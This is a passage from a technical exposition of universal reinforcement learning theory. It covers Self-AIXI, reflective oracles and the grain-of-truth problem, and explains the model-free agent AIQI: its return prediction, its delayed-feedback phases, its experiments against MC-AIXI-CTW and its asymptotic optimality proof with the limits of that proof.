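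The repaired agent has a guarantee that AIXI lacks, because it tries button B by chance even when it is too impatient to do so deliberately. Kim and Lee also show that if an agent is near-optimal in every environment of the class, it becomes near-optimal in the mixture. The repaired agent therefore approaches the Bayes-optimal value from the histories it reaches, which is what the original theorem was meant to show.

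### An agent among its own hypotheses

The repair does not resolve Wyeth's first objection, that nobody had shown how ζ could contain the policy of the agent that uses it. This is a case of the grain-of-truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993 for players in infinitely repeated games. Each player holds beliefs about the others' strategies and plays the best response to those beliefs. For the players to learn to predict each other, their beliefs must give some probability to the strategies the others actually use, and those strategies depend on the others' own beliefs.

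The condition is easy to meet for small classes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players does better in any one round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One class that meets the condition consists of the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until either player defects, and then always defect. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, one of them is a best response. The problem is much harder for large classes. Nachbar, and later Foster and Young, proved that several natural versions of it have no solution.

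Using the class of computable policies doesn't solve the problem for Self-AIXI, because a mixture over all of them is not computable, and neither, in general, is the policy π_S that acts on it. Catt and colleagues suggest adding π_S to the class by hand. This works for the environment mixture, because adding ξ to its own components leaves the average unchanged. But adding π_S to the policies in ζ changes ζ, which can change the best actions and therefore π_S itself. The agent needs a class that contains the π_S derived from the mixture over that class.

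Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano provided the tool in 2015 with reflective oracles. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program T outputs symbol α on input x greater than p?", where T may use random bits and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

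This last rule prevents contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether it will output α with a probability above one half, and then outputs α only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the probability would be 0, and if it always answered no, the probability would be 1, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs α with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case where the rule allows the oracle to randomise, so its answers are consistent.

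Some programs never finish. If a program outputs α with probability 0.5, outputs β with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle sets the probability of α to a fixed number between 0.5 and 0.7 and assigns the rest to β. Every program with access to the oracle therefore defines probabilities that sum to 1. Other programs can estimate these probabilities by binary search, and ten queries to the oracle narrow a probability to an interval about 0.001 wide.

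If the class contains all policies that a program can compute with the oracle's help, it also contains a mixture that dominates the whole class and the policy that acts on that mixture. To compare two actions, the agent can ask the oracle whether a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ + ½(Q(a) − Q(b)) does so with probability more than one half. The oracle answers yes if a is better and no if b is better. In a tie it may randomise, so the agent has to accept random choices between equally good actions. Kim and Lee define both AIQI and the repaired Self-AIXI to allow such choices.

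*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used such a class for agents in unknown games and showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable. The fuller version, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor), also covers Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which the 2016 paper had not solved correctly. The fuller version proves that Bayesian players in a known repeated game come to play approximately like a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

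Random choices matter in games such as matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If either player's choice were predictable, the other would exploit it. With the oracle, the two sides can have exactly equal value for both players, who then choose at random. The impossibility theorems don't apply because such a class violates their assumptions. Nachbar's theorem requires roughly that every random strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class, while Foster and Young perturb the rewards by arbitrary real numbers, which destroys the exact ties.

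Bayesian players may explore unknown games too little, as AIXI does, so Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling. A player draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that each such player is within ε of a best response converges to 1.

The same paper applies the oracle to self-prediction and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. This answers Wyeth's first objection to the Self-AIXI paper and provides a large class to which the repaired theorem applies. The resulting policies are limit computable, like the near-optimal versions of AIXI.

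### Agents that are part of their world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so its own actions give it no evidence about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, drops this separation. Its agents use a single mixture over "universes", each of which generates both the percepts and the agent's actions. Reflective oracles again allow the hypotheses to include the true universe, which contains the agent.

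A joint mixture matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let q be the probability that the copy does the same as the agent. The expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and 5 − 4q for defecting, so cooperation is better if q is above 5/7. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own always prefers to defect.

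Meulemans and colleagues show that the simplicity prior favours such links between agents, since a universe in which two agents run similar programs has a shorter description than one in which their programs are unrelated. They prove that their agents converge to a new type of equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour resembles other agents' behaviour. This can lead to cooperation that a Nash equilibrium rules out.

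An agent with joint beliefs may differ less from Self-AIXI than it appears to. Wyeth observes that, with a reflective oracle, the separate mixtures and the joint mixture assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can then approximately learn that it is part of its environment, and an agent with joint beliefs can learn that it isn't.

### Five small experiments

The appendix to Catt and colleagues' paper compares two computable agents, MC-Self-AIXI and the baseline, MC-AIXI-CTW. MC-Self-AIXI replaces the random actions in the baseline's simulations with predictions from a second context tree model that has learned from the agent's own behaviour. Each agent had 10,000 steps of experience and 500 simulations per action. The table gives the average reward over the last 2,000 steps.

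| Problem | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction helped in the first three problems, and Catt and colleagues report no significant difference in the other two. The grid score of 0.24 equals the score Veness and colleagues obtained in 2011 with 25,000 steps. The Kuhn poker scores are on a different scale from those of 2011.

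The evidence is thin, since each result comes from a single run. The baseline also did much worse in the cheese maze than the original agent, which reached 1.28 with a quarter of the experience and the same number of simulations. A different exploration schedule may explain this. The experiments also don't test an agent without planning, because both agents still search. MC-Self-AIXI resembles the version with a second predictor that Veness and colleagues tried in 2011.

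## How AIQI predicts its own returns

To value an action, Self-AIXI predicts percepts and its own later actions, but it uses these predictions only to compute the expected return. Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), which Kim and Lee presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, predicts the return directly. Like AIXI, it keeps a Bayesian mixture, but its hypotheses are return-predictors instead of environments. A return-predictor gives the probability of each possible return given a history and an action.

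At every step, the agent does the following:

1. For each available action, it uses the mixture to compute the probabilities of the possible returns, and averages them to get a Q-value.
2. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Otherwise it picks an action at random.
3. It adds the action and the resulting percept to the history. If the new reward completes an earlier return, it updates the mixture with that return.

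The exploration rate τ is fixed, so the agent never stops trying actions that look bad. In slides for a March 2026 talk, Kim and Lee explain that the predictions have to become accurate for every action, not just the one the agent prefers. An agent that only pressed button A would never observe the returns that follow button B, so it could not correct a wrong prediction for B.

### A return the agent can observe

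The full return includes rewards arbitrarily far in the future, so the agent can never observe it. AIQI instead predicts the return over a horizon of H steps:

$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\,\bigl(r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\cdots+\gamma^{H-1}r_{t+H-1}\bigr)$$

The missing rewards have a total weight of γ^H, so a long enough horizon makes the difference as small as desired. The agent then rounds this return down to a multiple of 1/M:

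$$z_t=\frac{\lfloor M\,R_{t,H}\rfloor}{M}$$

The discretization level M is the number of values z can take, from 0 to (M−1)/M. Rounding changes a return by less than 1/M, but it can hide small differences between actions. With M = 4, returns of 0.5 and 0.7 both become 0.5.

Kim and Lee point out that rounding is not necessary here, because a finite set of rewards can produce only finitely many discounted sums over H steps. They round because some other ways of discounting allow infinitely many sums, which would complicate the proofs and the programming. Rounding also avoids the huge number of possible returns that discounting caused for Compress and Control.

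### The problem of delayed feedback

A Bayesian predictor learns by comparing its forecasts with what happened. AIXI can do this after every percept, and Self-AIXI can also do it after each of its own actions. AIQI has to wait for H rewards before it can check a forecast.

Because of this delay, when the agent chooses an action at time t, it does not yet know the returns of the last H − 1 steps. This makes it hard to use the natural arrangement of the data, which inserts each return into the history right after its action and uses the mixture to predict the next return.

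For example, let H = 2, γ = 0.5 and M = 4. The return is then ½r_t + ¼r_{t+1}. If rewards are 0 or 1, the only possible returns are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so rounding doesn't change them. Suppose the agent has two actions, left and right, and has alternated between them for six steps.

| Time | Action | Reward | Return z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Left | 1 | 0.5 |
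| 4 | Right | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Left | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Right | 0 | 0 or 0.25, depending on the reward at time 7 |

At time 7, the agent has to predict z₇ without knowing z₆. If it trained a predictor on older stretches of the history, where every return is available, the predictor would come to rely on the previous return, which is always missing when the agent has to act. In those stretches, the previous return often reveals the next reward. For example, if z₆ were 0.25, the reward at time 7 would have to be 1, and z₇ would be at least 0.5.

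Kim and Lee solve this by inserting a return only every N steps, where the period N is at least H. To predict z at time t, the agent uses the returns from times t − N, t − 2N and so on. The most recent return depends on rewards only up to time t − N + H − 1, which is at most t − 1, so all these returns are available.

With N = 3, the agent at time 7 inserts the returns of times 4 and 1, which are 0.25 and 0.5. Writing a for actions and e for percepts, the sequence is

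$$a_1\,\mathbf{0.5}\,e_1\;\;a_2e_2\;\;a_3e_3\;\;a_4\,\mathbf{0.25}\,e_4\;\;a_5e_5\;\;a_6e_6\;\;a_7\;\;?$$

and the question mark is the return the agent has to predict. At time 8 it uses the returns of times 2 and 5, and at time 9 those of times 3 and 6. By then it knows the reward at time 7, and therefore z₆.

The agent needs N separate mixtures, one for each of these interleaved sets of times, which Kim and Lee call phases. Each mixture uses the complete record of actions and percepts but learns from only one return in every N. This slows learning considerably when the horizon is long. For γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of about 460 steps requires at least 460 mixtures. After a million steps, each has learned from fewer than 2,200 returns, whereas AIXI's single mixture would have learned from a million percepts.

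Learning from temporal differences, as Q-learning does, would avoid the wait. Kim and Lee list it as future work for AIQI.

### Choosing an action

The mixture for phase n, written ψ_n, averages its return-predictors φ by their current weights:

$$\psi_n(z\mid h,a)=\sum_{\phi}\omega_n(\phi\mid h)\,\phi(z\mid h,a)$$

When a return in that phase becomes available, the agent multiplies the weight of each φ by the probability φ gave that return, divided by the probability the whole mixture gave it. This is the same use of Bayes' rule as in AIXI. The estimated Q-value is the average return under the mixture:

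$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_{z}z\,\psi_n(z\mid h,a)$$

Suppose the mixture in the example contains two return-predictors, each with an initial weight of 1/2. The first ignores the action and gives each of the four returns a probability of 1/4. The second gives returns of 0.5 and 0.75 a probability of 1/2 each if the agent goes left, and returns of 0 and 0.25 a probability of 1/2 each if it goes right.

By time 7, the agent has seen a return of 0.5 after left and one of 0.25 after right in this phase. The first predictor gave this pair of returns a probability of 1/16 and the second gave it 1/4. The second therefore has 80 per cent of the weight, and the Q-values are

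left: 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.575

right: 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.175.

The agent goes left unless it happens to explore. It has not worked out which percept would follow or what it would do at time 8.

But these values will soon be out of date. If left always gives a reward of 1, an agent that has learned to go left will usually get a return of 0.75 after going left, because it will go left again at the next step. It got the earlier returns of 0.5 while it was still alternating. The table of returns in the button game had the same problem.

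AIQI can predict its own returns even as its behavior changes, because its return-predictors take the whole history into account. For example, one of them might predict a return of 0.5 after the agent goes left if it has been alternating, and 0.75 once it has gone left ten times in a row. Kim and Lee describe AIQI as treating the entire history as produced by a single policy. A policy specifies how to act after every possible history, so an agent that learns is still following one fixed policy, which includes how it responds to experience. AIQI has to predict the returns of that policy.

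### The agent's own grain of truth

For the mixtures to learn the right predictions, each must include the correct return-predictor. In an environment ν, this is

$$\phi^*(z\mid h,a)=\nu^{\hat\pi}(z_t=z\mid h,a)$$

where π̂ is AIQI's own policy. It gives the true probability of each return if the agent takes action a and then continues to act as AIQI would. Kim and Lee's grain-of-truth condition is that φ* belongs to the hypothesis class of all N mixtures. For the guarantee to cover a whole class of environments, the condition has to hold in each of them.

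The difficulty is that φ* depends on the mixtures themselves, because the agent's predictions determine which action it will prefer later. Suppose τ is 0.1 in the example, so the agent takes its preferred action 95 per cent of the time. After the agent goes left now, the correct probability of a return of 0.75 is 0.95 if it will prefer left at the next step, and 0.05 if it will prefer right.

Self-AIXI has the same problem, and Kim and Lee use the same remedy, which is to define the class with a reflective oracle. The condition holds in such a class, and they prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for suitable values of H, M, N and τ.

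### What makes AIQI model-free

AIQI uses percepts as evidence but never predicts them. Its mixtures assign probabilities only to returns, so the agent cannot use them to generate possible futures for planning. It also does not need to model details unrelated to reward, such as an irrelevant clock.

Kim and Lee took inspiration from Self-AIXI and describe AIQI as a modification of it that also removes the environment model. AIQI has much in common with Compress and Control.

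| | Self-AIXI | Compress and Control | AIQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns to predict | Percepts and its own actions | States, given an action and the return that followed, and how often each return occurs | Returns, given the history and an action |
| How it gets a Q-value | Averages over futures generated by its two models | Applies Bayes' rule, then averages the returns | Averages the predicted returns |
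| When it can learn from a step | At once | After all the rewards in its horizon | After all the rewards in its horizon |
| Setting of the convergence proof | General environments | A fixed policy in a finite Markov decision process | General environments |

Compress and Control predicts states from returns, whereas AIQI predicts returns from the history, so it takes a game screen as input and does not have to predict it. The proof for Compress and Control uses a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, which does not record what the agent has learned. AIQI's policy depends on the whole history, which does record this, so AIQI can count as following one policy throughout, even as it learns.

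The main drawback of removing the environment model is that AIQI, unlike Self-AIXI, cannot separate the effects of its environment from the effects of its own behaviour. If Self-AIXI's policy changes, its environment model remains valid and only the model of its actions has to adapt. AIQI's returns depend on both the environment and its policy, so a policy change can make everything it has learned about returns misleading. For the same reason, AIQI can fail when it continues from a history that another policy produced.

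Kim and Lee call AIQI essentially a form of on-policy Monte Carlo control: it learns from the completed returns of its own behaviour and tries to improve that behaviour at every step. They describe this method as the most primitive kind of model-free reinforcement learning. AIQI is new mainly in combining this method with a Bayesian mixture over complete histories.

### AIQI-CTW

The ideal AIQI is uncomputable, so Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW. It predicts returns using context tree weighting (CTW), with one CTW model for each of the N phases. Actions, percepts and returns are all encoded as bits and can all serve as context, but each model updates its probabilities only on the return bits. To choose an action, AIQI-CTW computes the probability of every possible return after each action and uses these probabilities to calculate the action's exact average return.

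Kim and Lee compared the two agents on three of the problems from 2011, with eight random seeds for each.

| | Biased rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4×4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of both agents | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| AIQI-CTW: period N | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| AIQI-CTW: discretization level M | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Context depth of both agents, in bits | 32 | 42 | 96 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW: simulations per action | 200 | 200 | 40 |
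| AIQI-CTW: total steps | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW: total steps | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The experiments tracked a moving average of the reward against both wall-clock time and the number of environment steps. In all three problems, AIQI-CTW had an advantage when computing time was limited.

In rock-paper-scissors, AIQI-CTW spends its time evaluating nine returns for each of three actions, or 27 probabilities. MC-AIXI-CTW spends its time running 200 simulations of up to four steps, which sample up to 800 percepts in total. On the grid, AIQI-CTW evaluates 52 probabilities and MC-AIXI-CTW samples up to 480 percepts.

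### How much the comparison shows

AIQI's speed advantage is the firmest result because another programmer has reproduced it. In *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, Noah (2026) announced a new implementation of both agents in March. In this library, AIQI-CTW completes 5 to 10 times as many steps per second as MC-AIXI-CTW and uses less memory. Kim and Lee had based both of their agents on *pyaixi*, a version of MC-AIXI-CTW written entirely in Python, so slow code might have exaggerated the time tree search takes. Noah's MC-AIXI-CTW is 70 to 140 times faster than the one in *pyaixi*, so the speed advantage of AIQI-CTW does not depend on comparing it with a slow implementation. Noah also found that both agents can benefit about equally from parallel processors.

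Noah's announcement includes no rewards for AIQI-CTW, so it does not confirm that the agent also plays better for the same computing time. The library can't repeat Kim and Lee's tests exactly either, because the source code of *infotheory 1.1.1* accepts only powers of two for M, which rules out 9 and 13. It does follow their design in using a separate model for each phase and updating as soon as the last reward of a return arrives. According to the documentation of *infotheory 1.1.1*, users can also replace CTW with other predictors, including neural networks, which would allow tests of AIQI on problems that are too hard for context trees.

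The evidence about reward is weaker because MC-AIXI-CTW had so little experience and search. It ran for a tenth as many steps as AIQI-CTW, and explored for only the first half of them. Kim and Lee say that they shortened its runs, and reduced its simulations on the grid, to keep the running time manageable. The requirements that Veness and colleagues reported for optimal or near-optimal play were much higher:

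| | Learning steps, 2011 | Learning steps, 2026 | Simulations per action, 2011 | Simulations per action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 200 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 40 |

Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play in these problems with orders of magnitude more computation. Their result therefore compares how well the agents play with little computation, and gives little evidence about which would eventually play better.

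If both agents get the same amount of time, a tenfold difference in steps may be fair. If AIQI-CTW is 5 to 10 times faster, as in Noah's library, MC-AIXI-CTW would complete 10,000 to 20,000 steps in the time AIQI-CTW takes for 100,000. This favours AIQI-CTW in a simulated game, where extra steps are easy to run. A robot that needs several seconds to carry out each action would gain little from choosing it faster, so an agent that learned more from each step would be preferable.

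The plots against the number of steps should help with that second case, but the two agents explored on different schedules. MC-AIXI-CTW stopped exploring after 5,000 steps. AIQI-CTW started with almost entirely random actions and reduced their share by 0.01 per cent per step, so it was still choosing more than a third of its actions at random at step 10,000, when MC-AIXI-CTW's runs ended. It took about 46,000 steps to reach its final exploration rate of 1 per cent. In rock-paper-scissors, however, MC-AIXI-CTW's exploration fell so slowly that at least 95 per cent of its actions were random throughout the learning period. A difference in reward at a given step may therefore reflect these schedules as much as how well the agents learn.

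The simpler planner of 2011 had come close to the full tree search on all three problems, so an agent can give up the search there with little loss in performance. Extended Tiger, where the simpler planner failed, would be a harder test for an agent that doesn't plan, because the agent must learn the value of sitting still and listening from the returns of its own earlier attempts.

Rounding was unlikely to cause trouble either. Four rounds of rock-paper-scissors, each with a reward of −1, 0 or 1, have nine possible totals, and twelve grid steps with a reward of 0 or 1 have thirteen. M matches these numbers in both problems, so without discounting each possible total would have its own value. A problem with a long horizon and many different rewards would force the agent to round more coarsely or to learn the probabilities of many more returns. It would also divide the data among more phases.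 On the grid, with twelve phases, each CTW model learned from only about 8,300 of the 100,000 returns.

The experiments don't test the optimality theorem. Kim and Lee set N equal to H, which is enough to make every inserted return available, but their proof requires a larger N. They regard the extra steps as a purely theoretical device and leave them out of the program. A context tree of limited depth also cannot represent every way returns may depend on the history, so AIQI-CTW generally lacks the grain of truth that the theorem assumes.

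## Why AIQI becomes near-optimal, and how weak the guarantee is

Kim and Lee proved that the ideal AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability one its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible from the history it has reached. The main obstacle to the proof also undermined the original argument for Self-AIXI. An agent gathers evidence about the futures its own behaviour produces, but the best policy may lead to different ones, as in the island example.

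The proof has four steps. First, AIQI's forecasts of returns become accurate. Second, random exploration extends this accuracy to futures that AIQI rarely chooses. Third, accurate forecasts make each choice nearly the best one, given how AIQI will act later. Fourth, an inequality shows that if every choice is nearly the best in this sense, the whole policy is nearly optimal.

### Accurate forecasts for actions the agent avoids

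The proof compares two ways of generating AIQI's future. In both, the true environment produces the percepts and AIQI chooses the actions. One uses the true returns for a given phase, while the other draws them at random from that phase's mixture. The grain-of-truth condition ensures dominance, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem the total variation distance between the two versions goes to zero with probability one. Since there are only N phases, for any β > 0 there is a time after which the distances for all phases stay below β.

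A small distance still allows large errors about rare events. If an agent takes an action once in a thousand times, its forecast of what follows that action can be entirely wrong while adding only 0.001 to the distance.

Exploration limits how rare an action can be. Suppose that a deterministic policy, which fixes one action after each history, takes over from AIQI at time t. As in the repaired Self-AIXI, exploration gives any k actions in a row a probability of at least (τ/|A|)^k. The forecast errors along the policy's path can therefore exceed the overall error by at most the inverse of that probability. For a forecast l steps ahead, this gives

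$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_a \delta_\psi(h_{<t+l},a)\Bigr]\;<\;2\beta\left(\frac{|A|}{\tau}\right)^{l+1}$$

where δ_ψ(h,a) adds up the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of all possible returns after action a. The expectation is over the percepts that the environment would produce under the deterministic policy.

The bound gets worse quickly as l grows. With two actions and τ = 0.1, it grows by a factor of 20 per step. If β is one in a million, the bound on the error is 0.00004 for the present choice and 0.32 for a choice three steps later.

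### What the spare steps are for

This bound holds only for forecasts up to N − H steps ahead, which is why the proof needs a period N longer than the horizon H. To predict the return at a later step m, AIQI uses the return at step m − N, which depends on rewards up to step m − N + H − 1. The proof applies the Blackwell-Dubins theorem to the record at time t, so that record must already contain these rewards, which it does for m up to t + N − H.

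Suppose H is 66, N is 104 and AIQI is about to act at step 1,000. The proof can then cover choices up to step 1,038, because the mixture for that step was last updated with the return of step 934, which was complete after the reward at step 999. The mixture for step 1,039 must be updated with the return of step 935, which includes the reward at step 1,000, which is not yet known. If N equals H, as in Kim and Lee's experiments, the proof can cover only the present choice.

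### From single choices to a whole policy

The error in AIQI's Q-value estimates comes from the forecasts, from rounding, which adds up to 1/M, and from rewards beyond the horizon H, which add up to γ^H. The proof chooses H so that γ^H is at most some small number η.

The one-step gap measures how much AIQI could gain by choosing its next action perfectly and then continuing with its own policy π:

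$$\delta_1(h)=\max_a Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

If every estimate is within d of the true Q-value, the action with the highest estimate has a true Q-value at most 2d below the best. For example, if the true values are 0.60 and 0.55 and the estimates are 0.57 and 0.58, AIQI picks the worse action and loses 0.05, which is less than 2 × 0.03. Random exploration loses at most another τ, though the proof uses a looser bound of 2τ.

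A policy can have a small one-step gap at the present moment and still be poor. Suppose an agent's policy is not to swim, so it would sink if it jumped into the water. Staying on land is then its best choice, and its one-step gap there is zero, even if swimming across would bring a much higher return. The gap appears only in the water, where the agent could gain by swimming. The proof therefore has to add up the gaps along the path a better policy would take.

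Let δ_∞(h) be the full shortfall, V*(h) − V^π(h), and let a′ be the action whose optimal Q-value exceeds its Q-value under π by the most. The immediate reward after a′ is the same under both policies, so the two values differ only from the next step on, and discounting multiplies that difference by γ. This gives

$$\delta_\infty(h)\;\le\;\delta_1(h)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta_\infty(ha'e)\bigr]$$

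The same inequality applies to the shortfall on the right-hand side. Repeating it L times gives

$$\delta_\infty(h_{<t})\;\le\;\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^{l}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta_1(h_{<t+l})\bigr]+\gamma^{L}$$

The last term is γ^L because a shortfall is at most 1. The actions a′ along this path form a deterministic policy, so the earlier bound on forecast errors applies to every gap in the sum, provided L ≤ N − H + 1.

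At this point, Catt and colleagues had to assume that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Kim and Lee instead stop after L steps. Exploration handles those steps, and discounting makes later ones unimportant.

### The theorem and its numbers

The theorem requires the grain of truth to hold in every environment of the class and sets four conditions on AIQI's parameters. Kim and Lee also list these four conditions in their slides. The table gives the values for ε = 0.1 with two discount factors.

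| Parameter | Condition | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate τ | At most ε(1 − γ)/10 | At most 0.001 | At most 0.0001 |
| Discretization level M | At least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) | At least 1,000 | At least 10,000 |
| Horizon H | γ^H at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | 66 | 917 |
| Period N | At least H + log_γ(ε/5) | 104 | 1,307 |

Once the distances are below β, the shortfall is less than

$$\gamma^{L}+\frac{2\eta+2/M+2\tau}{1-\gamma}+4\beta\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^{l}\left(\frac{|A|}{\tau}\right)^{l+1}$$

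The conditions limit the loss from each of four sources to a fifth of ε. These are the end of the chain, the rewards beyond the horizon, rounding and exploration. The remaining fifth is for forecast errors, and the proof obtains it by setting

$$\beta=\frac{\varepsilon\,\tau}{20\,|A|}\left[\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{\gamma\,|A|}{\tau}\right)^{l}\right]^{-1}$$

For γ = 0.9, two actions and τ = 0.001, the first factor is 2.5 × 10^(−6). The chain has L = 39 links, and each term of the sum is 1,800 times the one before. The last term, 1,800^38, is about 5 × 10^123 and makes up nearly the whole sum. The required β is therefore about 5 × 10^(−130). For γ = 0.99, it is about 10^(−1,682).

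This number is a sufficient condition for the proof, not a measured learning time. The proof assumes that AIQI would take each action along the better path only by exploring, with a probability of 0.0005 per action. But AIQI takes the action it prefers with a probability of 0.9995. If the better path differs from AIQI's preferences at only one of 39 steps, AIQI follows that path with a probability of about 0.0005, and forecasts along it need far less precision.

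Dividing ε differently among the five sources still wouldn't make the requirement realistic. For γ = 0.9, the chain needs at least 22 links, because 0.9^21 is above 0.1. The exploration rate must stay below 0.005. These two limits alone force β below 10^(−57). A practical bound would need to account for how often AIQI already chooses good actions.

### AIXI, other agents and other discounts

The theorem also implies that AIQI is asymptotically ε-Bayes-optimal. After any history, AIQI's shortfall in the mixture ξ is at most the average of its shortfalls in the individual environments, weighted by their current probabilities:

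$$V^*_\xi(h)-V^\pi_\xi(h)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\bigl[V^*_\nu(h)-V^\pi_\nu(h)\bigr]$$

With probability one, AIQI becomes near-optimal, on the history that occurs, in every environment that keeps some weight in the limit. The weights of the other environments go to zero, so AIQI's shortfalls in them stop mattering.

In this sense, AIQI approaches the value AIXI would achieve from AIQI's history, which can differ a great deal from AIXI's own history. In the button example with γ = 0.2, AIXI presses only A, but AIQI eventually presses B by chance, and from then on AIXI would press the same button as AIQI if given the same history. AIXI still has the higher expected return from the first step, under its own prior, because it avoids exploration that it expects to lower its return.

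The result extends to several AIQI agents playing the same game, because each can treat the game and the other agents together as its own environment. If each agent has the grain of truth for that environment and uses parameters for a tolerance of ε/2, then with probability one there is a time after which every agent stays within ε of a best response to the others. From then on, their policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

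*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* shows only that the probability of such a near-best response converges to 1 for its Thompson-sampling agents, so they could keep lapsing forever. For example, an agent that lapses independently with probability 1/t at each step t never stops lapsing, even though that probability goes to zero. AIQI's guarantee rules out endless lapses larger than ε. But AIQI needs new parameters for a smaller ε, whereas the Thompson-sampling guarantee holds for every ε with the same agents. Neither result guarantees a good outcome for the group, since defecting forever is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

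Kim and Lee also extend their results to other ways of discounting, provided the ratio of each reward's weight to the previous reward's weight eventually stays below some λ less than 1. λ then replaces γ in the conditions. This keeps the effective horizon bounded, so a fixed H remains long enough. The discount sequence 1/(k(k+1)) fails this requirement because its ratios approach 1. At step t, an agent using it must look 999t steps ahead before the remaining weight falls to 0.001 of the total from step t onward, so any fixed horizon eventually becomes too short.

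Slow discounting is a problem for other agents too. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that under this discount sequence, no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal (optimal on average over time) in every deterministic computable environment.

### No rate of convergence

The theorem does not bound how long AIQI takes to become near-optimal. For a large class of environments, no agent can have a single time bound that holds in all of them, because two environments can be identical up to any chosen step and then reward opposite actions. No policy can be near-optimal in both at that step.

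Even for a single environment, the wait can be extremely long. An example comes from Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. In one environment, the agent can go up for a reward of 0.5 or down for a reward of 0, so a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop going down many times in a row. In a second environment, after enough consecutive downs, every later down gives a reward of 1. A deterministic agent that no longer goes down that many times in a row receives the same percepts in both environments, so it never discovers the better reward.

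AIQI's random exploration eventually produces the run of downs that the environment requires. With γ = 0.9, the construction requires three in a row. If AIQI has settled on up and τ is 0.001, this takes about eight billion steps on average. If the environment required five, it would take about 3 × 10^16 steps. Always going down would still be worth about 0.66 from the start in that environment, so AIQI would fall short by more than ε = 0.1 until it found the run. The waits come from how AIQI explores, so a tighter proof would not shorten them.

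### Exact optimality

Because τ is fixed, AIQI never becomes exactly optimal in environments where a wrong action reduces reward. If one of two buttons always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, AIQI's value can't exceed 1 − τ/2, which is 0.9995 for τ = 0.001.

Letting τ shrink over time would remove this loss but could also stop AIQI from learning. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that explores with probability 1/t may never learn about events that become exponentially rarer. Suppose a light comes on at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and button B gives more reward than button A only when the light is on. The exploration probabilities at those steps sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Because this sum is finite, the agent explores on only finitely many of these steps with probability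 one, and it may never learn to press B when the light is on. A slower decrease would handle this case but fail when the light comes on even more rarely.

An agent with an environment model can, however, achieve exact strong asymptotic optimality. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more. For every length, Inq plans an "expedition" that maximises the expected change in its beliefs about the environment. It takes the next action of an expedition with a probability proportional to that expected change, up to a cap that is lower for longer expeditions. Inq's prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, which limits how much it can learn, so the exploration probability goes to zero. As it does, Inq's forecasts become accurate for every course of action over any fixed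 number of steps.

AIQI has no beliefs about environments, so it can't calculate such a change. It could instead measure how much an action would change the weights of its return-predictors, but nobody has shown that this would be enough.

### No computable agent with the full guarantee

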